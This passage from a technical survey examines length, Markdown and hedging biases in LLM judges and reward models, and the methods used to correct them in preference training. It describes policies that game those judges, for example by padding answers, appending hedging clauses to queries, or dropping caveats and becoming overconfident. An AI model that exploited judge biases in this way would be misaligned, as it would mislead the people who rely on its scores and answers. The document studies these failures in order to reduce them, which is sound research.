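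PFP had the shortest answers and the highest scores of the methods in the table. Its 15.24% win rate is the best of three runs, which averaged 14.61%. The paper gives only one run for iterative DPO, so PFP's advantage of about two points is uncertain. The difference in length is clearer, since PFP's answers grew only from 1,135 to 1,187 characters over its four rounds. Answers from another method, which also labelled pairs with the policy's own implied reward but used no feature prompts, reached 2,412 characters.

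The varied system prompts seem to have kept answers short, and preserving the mix may not have contributed. When the researchers assigned features at random, answers still averaged only 1,211 characters. The win rate fell to 11.58%, however, so matching the proportions seems to have improved answer quality.

PFP also can't remove a bias already in the labels, because it preserves their proportions. The paper describes these labels as human preferences, but GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's scores, so PFP keeps the policy aligned with GPT-4's preferences as GPT-4o interprets them.

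### Comparing each answer with its group

A fixed penalty per character penalizes a long proof at the same rate as a padded greeting. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) instead used a penalty that depends on the other answers to the same prompt. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, about a tenth of them active for any one token, and it writes out its reasoning before its final answer.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano for chat with reinforcement learning, using 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as the judge, comparing two final answers at a time and scoring each from 1 to 5. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the 16 answers in a circle and compared each with its neighbour, which takes 16. Each answer was judged twice, in different positions, and the average of its scores was its base reward.

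Response length rose rapidly under this reward. NVIDIA doesn't call this reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the judge didn't receive. The extra reasoning could raise the reward only through its effect on the final answer. NVIDIA objected that chat prompts seldom need so much thinking. The penalty on reasoning therefore mainly saves computation, while the penalty on final answers also counteracts any bias the judge has toward long ones.

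For each answer $i$, the charge on the reasoning uses its length $\ell_i$ and the shortest, longest and average lengths in the group. NVIDIA's formula, with its terms rearranged, is

$$\Delta_i = \lambda\,\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_i}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

A second term does the same for the length of the final answer, also with a coefficient of 0.5, and both terms are added to the base reward. The adjustments within a group sum to zero. The answer with the shortest reasoning also gets a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. There is a matching bonus for the shortest final answer.

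As an invented example, take a group of four.

| Answer | Base reward | Reasoning (tokens) | Final answer (tokens) | Adjustment | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.50 | 1,800 | 600 | −0.54 | 3.96 |
| B | 4.25 | 600 | 400 | +0.23 | 4.48 |
| C | 3.50 | 1,200 | 500 | −0.15 | 3.35 |
| D | 3.00 | 400 | 300 | +0.46 | 3.46 |

B's reasoning is 400 tokens below the average of 1,000 and the range is 1,400, so it earns a bonus of $0.5 \times 400/1{,}400 = 0.14$. Its final answer adds 0.08. B overtakes A, which was only slightly better and much longer. D has the shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer but gets no bonus because its base reward is too low. It still overtakes C, which the judge preferred by half a point.

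Dividing by the range has side effects. If all the final answers had between 400 and 410 tokens, the shortest would still gain half a point relative to the longest. If one answer had 20,000 tokens, the adjustments for the others would be almost identical.

According to NVIDIA, verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. Its report doesn't include a comparison run without the verbosity control.

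### When a length term reverses a judgment

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested NVIDIA's control and found that it can make training discourage good answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for this kind of training, makes answers that beat their group's average reward more likely and the others less likely. Adjusting rewards for length before that comparison can move a good answer below the average. In the example above, if A's base reward were 4.25, equal to B's, A would start 0.50 above the group average and end 0.04 below it, so training would discourage an answer tied for best.

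Weng and colleagues also tested GR³, a method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) that multiplies the reward by a factor based on relative length. In that paper, plain GRPO doubled the length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR³, the length stayed at 1,178 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But when Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers, they found that it reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers when rewards were finely graded, compared with 0.3% when they reduced the same rewards to pass or fail.

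Their own method, QGLAS, first decides from quality alone which answers to encourage. It then gives the shorter ones a bonus, which is larger when the encouraged answers have similar scores. The comparison covers two models and averages quality over an instruction-following test and two parts of Arena-Hard.

| | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Quality gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
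| No length control | 4,207 | 100% | 7,199 | 100% |
| NVIDIA's control | 2,877 | 74.9% | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| GR³ | 2,824 | 75.5% | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 102.0% | 4,904 | 98.4% |

If GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, favours long answers, part of the loss under the first two controls may come from shorter answers getting lower scores. That can't be the whole explanation if QGLAS kept its gain with equally short answers. But the token counts combine reasoning and final answers, so QGLAS could have saved mostly on reasoning and left the final answers long, which the judge might reward. Separate counts would show whether it did. The researchers also designed the winning method, and they used a different reward model from NVIDIA's, with a different scale.

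### What carries over to training in rounds

Continuous reinforcement learning has no separate rounds, but it has the same feedback as iterative DPO because the judge always scores answers from the latest policy. Without a strong penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, this feedback can continue for a long time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained without an effective penalty of this kind, and by the end of training, between 35% and 96% of answers to one set of professional questions hit a 5,000-token cap.

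The group-relative length penalty could also be used to rank answers for iterative DPO. In the example, the unadjusted scores would make A the chosen answer and D the rejected one, and A is twice as long as D. The adjusted scores would choose B over C, and B is the shorter of the two. *Thinking LLMs* did nearly the same thing, subtracting a rescaled length from a rescaled score. Even a small length term could still reverse the ranking of two answers with close scores.

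Errors accumulate in both settings. Every group has a shortest answer, so if the judge's scores did not depend on length, NVIDIA's length penalty would keep pushing answers shorter, with no target length at which to stop.

### Charging only some answers

Some later recipes apply the length penalty only to certain answers. In one run described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), an answer lost up to 0.25 if it passed 32,768 tokens and scored no better than its group's average. Late in the run, the researchers added a small group-relative length term.

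*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, does the reverse and penalizes length only in successful attempts. There is no penalty up to $N$ tokens, and a longer successful attempt of $n$ tokens receives a reward of $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$. Each doubling beyond $N$ lowers the reward by the same amount, so the penalty for each additional token shrinks as the attempt gets longer. Failures receive zero whatever their length, which leaves the model free to explore. *Beyond the Verdict* also applies no length penalty to failures and credits its length control to the Kimi team, which develops Moonshot AI's models.

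Success is easy to define when a program can test the result. Chat has no such test, so Weng and colleagues compare each response with the group's average instead.

### Reading a score that rises with length

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) could set a target length in *How2Everything* because they had a reference for every task. They extracted 351,000 how-to procedures from web pages and trained models to write the steps for a given goal, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's verdicts, decides whether the steps contain a critical failure, one that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time.

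The training reward adds this pass-or-fail verdict, a check that the steps are numbered correctly, and a length reward. With $r$ as the answer's length divided by the reference's, the length reward is 1 if $r$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\!\left(-5\cdot\frac{|r-1| - 0.2}{0.8}\right).$$

It is 0.42 at $r = 1.34$ and 0.13 at $r = 1.53$. Answers that are too short lose reward in the same way, so unlike a flat penalty, it doesn't favour ever shorter answers.

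| | Pass rate before training | With length reward | Tokens | Without length reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 98 | 54.4% | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 97 | 67.0% | 149 |

The references average 97 tokens. Chang and colleagues mark the runs without the length reward as preliminary and interpret their higher scores as length gaming. The 8-billion-parameter model's 67.0% would put it above Claude Opus 4.5 (64.3%) and just below GPT-5 (68.0%) on the same benchmark, which is hard to believe of a model whose answers grew by about 50 tokens.

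Chang and colleagues also analyzed answers from seven models that they hadn't trained this way. Each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference went with about 1.5% higher odds of passing, after adjusting for topic, number of steps and listed resources. They don't apply this estimate to their training runs. If we do, starting from the pass rates with the length reward, the extra length predicts pass rates of 55.7% and 67.6% without the reward. The actual rates were 54.4% and 67.0%. The runs without the length reward therefore gained about as many points as this judge usually gives for that much more text, with little sign of any other improvement.

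The extra text may still have been useful despite this calculation. Leaving out a cooking time or a temperature counts as a critical failure, and supplying one takes a few more words. The judge may be rewarding those details, or it may be passing procedures that merely look thorough. Finding out would require checking whether the added words fix failures in the shorter version.

The gains made at a fixed length are easier to trust because judges not used in training also found them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was 10.1 points according to the training judge, 8.8 according to GPT-5 and 8.0 according to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers report no check by other judges for the longer answers.

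The grading criteria affect how closely a judge's score follows answer length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where most rubric criteria require content to be present, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Meeting the criteria that require something to be absent was almost unrelated to length. According to the paper, longer answers also make more claims, each of which could be wrong, so a score based on presence can rise while accuracy falls.

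Hedging can raise a score in a similar way. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. Its reward came from a relevance model that slightly favoured queries sharing more words with the videos, so the rewriter learned to append clauses covering several things the user might have meant. The relevance model also processed each query only up to a token cap, so text beyond the cap did not affect the reward. The developers then multiplied the reward by two factors, one that shrinks once a query exceeds a target length and one that penalizes queries cut off at the cap.

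## Which traits judges favoured in tests of 2026, and how the bias is reduced

A length penalty is meant for judges that favour long answers, but tests published in 2026 suggest that not all judges do. Of five prompted language models, three preferred padded answers and one leaned slightly against them, while four recent reward models were less likely to pick a correct answer when it was wordy. The judges agreed more about other traits, as most preferred Markdown and most of the reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt.

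### Padded and truncated answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests whether judges prefer longer answers and, separately, whether they can recognise a complete answer. For the length test, a language model wrote answers to 50 questions and a longer version of each, meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. A judge that ignores filler should call a tie or prefer the short version. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so zero means no net preference.

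For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The longer version is better because the shorter one is missing material. A judge that always chose the longer version would pass this test but fail the padding test.

The runs took place from April to June 2025. Each judge first received a plain prompt asking for a verdict. One alternative prompt asked it to reason step by step before deciding. The "combined" strategy also asked for scores on five criteria, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

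| Judge | Padding score: plain | Reasoning first | Combined | Chose the complete answer: plain | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

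All five judges nearly always recognised the complete answer, so the differences lie in how they treat filler. With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 amounts to a net six pairs, which could be chance. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for that. The pairs are also less clean than the design suggests, because in 16 of the 50 the attempt at a longer version came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and counted whichever text was longer. (One summary line in the paper has every judge preferring the shorter text, which contradicts its own tables.)

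The two strategies strengthened the preference for padding in eight of the ten comparisons with the plain prompt and weakened it in one. Yet the combined strategy brought some judges closer to human votes on MT-Bench answers, raising agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. As with Yuan and colleagues' judge, part of the gain could come from favouring longer answers, as people do, so agreement with people is a poor check on whether a judge ignores length.

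A drop in ties may explain part of the increased preference for padding. When Claude reasoned before judging, its share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 24% to 4%, and a judge that stops calling ties has to pick a winner even when two answers say the same thing. But GPT-4o called more ties after reasoning, up from 4% to 11%, and its preference for padding still rose.

Milder measures had little effect. Judging in both orders with the plain prompt changed the padding score by at most 0.16 in either direction. Scoring the five criteria without the extra reasoning changed agreement with people by at most about two points. Soumik found no strategy that reduced the preference for length in all five judges.

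Judging in both orders may still suit training better than evaluation. On LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, this method lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points, because a tie counts as an error when one answer is clearly better. In training, a tie would normally remove the pair, so the policy would lose some data but wouldn't learn from a verdict that depended on which answer came first.

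### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik also had the judges compare the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. The scores, on the same scale as for padding, were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude and the Gemini models favoured Markdown far more strongly than padding, and Llama and GPT-4o favoured it at least about as strongly. The 2024 tests with bold text and lists also found strong format preferences in GPT-4 Turbo and several reward models.

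Some of this preference may be justified, since headings and lists make technical answers easier to follow. Claude's choices partly fit that explanation, as it chose Markdown every time for maths and factual questions but had no net preference for creative writing. Two human annotators, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices seem to have been close to arbitrary. That makes the judges' consistency look more like a bias towards Markdown than a response to quality, though two annotators are too few to settle it.

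Prompting the judges to reason first reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same prompt shifted Claude from slightly disfavouring padding to slightly favouring it, so anyone using the prompt to control formatting in a training loop would have to check length again.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

A prompted judge can receive different instructions, but a reward model only outputs a score. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that changes how the reward model calculates that score. Unlike the two-headed reward model, this correction doesn't require retraining.

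A reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which the last layer turns into a score. The researchers collected pairs of correct answers to the same questions, one concise and one verbose. They subtracted the average hidden state of the concise answers from that of the verbose answers, then scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that points from "concise" towards "verbose" in the space of hidden states.

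For any new answer with hidden state $h$, the product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the answer lies along that direction. The correction subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The last layer then scores $h'$ instead of $h$. If that layer simply multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights $w$, the new score works out to

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

The factor $w \cdot p$ is how much the model rewards a step in the verbose direction. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.2, and that $p \cdot h$ is 6 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The long answer then gains a 1-point advantage from wordiness, which the correction removes. If the factor is −0.2, the long answer instead loses a point for its wordiness, and the same correction restores it. Unlike a length penalty, the method therefore doesn't require guessing in advance whether the judge favours or penalises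 wordiness.

The researchers tested it on school maths questions, where a reward model had to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one averaging 184 words. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or a verbose rewrite (477 words).

| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred: before | After | Verbose correct answer preferred: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
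| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The four newer models had learned to penalise wordiness, probably because their developers had curated the training data against length bias. The correction recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of them, but the gain of about two points for the Skywork model built on Llama could be due to chance.

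DeBERTa scored 83.7% because it preferred longer answers, and the correct answers happened to be longer. When the correct and incorrect answers were of similar length, it did no better than chance. Without the preference for length, its score fell to 46.6%, about the level of guessing.

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions, and it may have introduced mistakes in the extra explanation even when it kept the right final answer. If so, a reward model that scored those answers lower would be partly right, and the correction would also remove some accurate scoring.

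Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction. The researchers call this non-inferior, but they allowed a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

In a test closer to training conditions, the researchers had reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Correcting the scores reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and improved the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers for four of the five models. The researchers calculated a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts because the right direction can depend on the kind of text. This could be a problem for training in rounds, where the policy's answers change each time. They didn't train a policy on the corrected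 scores.

The method did not work well on some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, because agreement with correct users and agreement with mistaken users lie along much the same direction.

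### Hedging and vague wording

*One Bias After Another* also measured how reward models score answers that express doubt. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions from four datasets. In their view, a good judge should prefer an unhedged correct answer to a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged wrong one.

| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points): before | After removing the hedging direction | Prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer (range over four datasets): before | After |
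|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2–10% | 50–83% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 1–10% | 47–76% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 3–24% | 60–70% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 6–63% | 57–80% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 27–39% | 44–49% |

Before the correction, the models nearly always scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a caveat. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for leaving out caveats. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time. So the direction of the bias can vary with the questions as well as the judge.

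After the correction, Skywork's Qwen3 8B model still scored the direct version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one 72% of the time on PlausibleQA questions it could answer, but only 32% of the time on those it got wrong. Its original scores had contained some information about its own uncertainty, which a general bias against hedging had hidden.

Removing too much of the confidence directions can destroy information about a model's accuracy. The researchers appended a stated confidence of low, medium or high to correct answers and checked whether the level each model preferred tracked its accuracy. For Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For its Llama model, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged, so the right strength has to be found for each model.

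All of the hedging results depend on one opening phrase, and readers respond very differently to different phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer in 4% of cases when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began with "I am certain it's". Reliance is not the same as preference, since a reader may value a warning and decide not to act on the answer. But a training signal that rewarded answers people acted on would favour certainty whether or not the policy had grounds for it.

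Vague wording is harder to isolate because vague answers often cover more topics and run longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer so that it mentions many aspects without detail, then to rewrite that version so that it goes deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length. For a question about a wine stain, the vague version might mention fabric type, the age of the stain and suitable cleaning products, while the concrete one explains how to blot the stain and soak the cloth. A judge that prefers the vague version can't be doing so because of length. Soumik's padded pairs can't separate vagueness from length, since the padded text is both longer and less dense in content.

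Nobody appears to have measured hedging or vagueness round by round. The reward-model results suggest that hedging would decline under these judges, but this prediction rests on single comparisons. As with bold text, the change would also depend on how often the policy hedged at the start.

### Style control in a public ranking

Style bias can also be handled after the comparisons are in, by adjusting the ranking and leaving the judge alone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for people's votes in August 2024. Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking fits the Bradley-Terry model, giving each chatbot a strength $\theta$. Style control, which Arena-Hard also offers, adds terms for the visible differences between the two answers:

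$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big).$$

The four $z$ terms stand for differences in token length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is a share of the total, so for length

$$z_1 = \frac{\text{len}_A - \text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A + \text{len}_B}.$$

The length term is 0.02 for an answer of 520 tokens against one of 500, but 0.33 for 40 against 20, because twenty extra tokens matter more in a short reply. The regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the style weights together from all the votes. A chatbot that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets less credit for those wins, because the regression attributes part of each one to the length weight, $\gamma_1$.

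With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a far larger weight than any of the Markdown features. Soumik's language-model judges mostly showed the opposite pattern, with Markdown outweighing padding. The two results aren't directly comparable, because longer answers in Chatbot Arena often contain more useful material, while Soumik's padding wasn't supposed to add any.

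The method's main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that its regression can't separate a preference for length from one for better content. BA-DPO's correction has the same problem. The regression may therefore take away credit that a chatbot earned by showing useful steps in a reasoning problem. The researchers wanted to run randomised trials to separate the two preferences.

The list of controls has since grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale of emotional tone, after newer models became more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, controls for length, Markdown and how long an answer takes to load. Each addition was for a trait that someone had already noticed, and neither paper controls for hedging.

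### How much longer than needed

A ranking with style control estimates how much length helps a model win, but not whether the model writes more than a question needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. The prompts are unclear inputs such as "help", factual questions with one short answer, and requests for a single line of code.

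The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt as a baseline. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the baseline, excluding Markdown symbols, or zero if it writes no more. For "Who wrote 1984?", the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so the 62-character reply "George Orwell wrote 1984, a dystopian novel published in 1949." scores 49. The overall index is the average of the three groups' median scores, which prevents a few very long replies from dominating.

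| Model | Index | Unclear inputs | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

These are five of the ten most concise of the 76 models tested, most of them current at the end of 2025. The shortest answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest. When asked for the largest planet, it replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added diameters and comparisons. Excess length also depends on the kind of prompt. GLM-4.7 added a median of 2 characters to one-line code but 138.5 when the input was unclear and the best reply was a short question.

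Borisov and colleagues report that excess length rises mildly with release date and conclude that verbosity tends to grow over time. The correlation across 57 models is only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation that small could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Their data support the more modest claim that progress in capability hasn't made models more concise when a short answer would do.

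YapBench can't show whether preference training caused the extra text, because the developers of most of these models don't publish how many rounds they ran or what their judges preferred. The same prompts would still be useful for comparing rounds of one training run, since better content can't explain why a policy's answers to "Who wrote 1984?" get longer.

### Style-debiased judging inside a training loop

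Even an imperfectly debiased judge can slow drift considerably. By the accumulation formula, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a moving reference, a bonus of 0.25 for bold text would multiply the odds of bold by about 1,800 over three ideal rounds. Removing four-fifths of the bonus would reduce that factor to about 4.5. The remaining bonus would still accumulate with each round, as would the bonus for any trait that the correction ignores.

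Ferrara and colleagues planted two biases in a preference dataset to test what happens when the correction leaves one out. They ended each answer with a first name that suggested both a gender and a race, and simulated voters who favoured certain names. Before training, the policy used each kind of name about half the time. After one round of ordinary DPO, it used the favoured kind in 96% to 99% of answers. When the researchers included both traits in the loss, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. When they included only one, the bias on the other trait remained, and BA-DPO removed only part of the bias on the included trait.

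Correcting one trait can also change another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with Skywork's Llama-based reward model as judge and a penalty on every token. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty is the likely cause.

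They describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The judge fits that account, because it is the same reward model that preferred confident wrong answers to hedged ones in at least 90% of cases on each dataset. But there may be a simpler mechanism too. Under the ideal update, the average level of any trait $t$ changes at the rate $\operatorname{Cov}(t, r)/\beta$. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per token from the reward therefore adds

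$$-\,\frac{\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(t, L)}{\beta}$$

to that rate. If answers that admit doubt tend to be longer, the penalty reduces hedging even when the judge has no opinion about it. The penalties here were also heavy, at 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, so a ten-token caveat cost at least 0.4 points. Dong and colleagues charged about a tenth as much at their one setting, if the two reward models' scores are on similar scales.

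This simpler mechanism doesn't explain every case. Formatted answers are usually longer, so the formula would predict that a length penalty reduces Markdown, but Ferrara and colleagues' strong penalty increased it. A length penalty can suppress traits that come with length, but it can also make the policy rely more on other traits the labels reward.

Correcting a judge's bias can move the bias elsewhere or remove too much of it, and tests on existing answers may not reveal either problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these problems from a real correction, even if the true quality of every answer were known. The fixed set doesn't contain the answers that the policy will write after training on the corrected judge. The paper classifies 30 published methods for reducing such biases and finds that none reported enough evidence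 to rule out both problems.

They propose testing a correction with at least two starting policies, either by training them on the corrected scores or by picking the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness. Each round of iterative DPO already produces a new policy and new answers, so developers could repeat these measurements after every round with little extra work. A script can count tokens, bold phrases and common hedges. Overconfidence is harder to detect because this requires questions with known answers.
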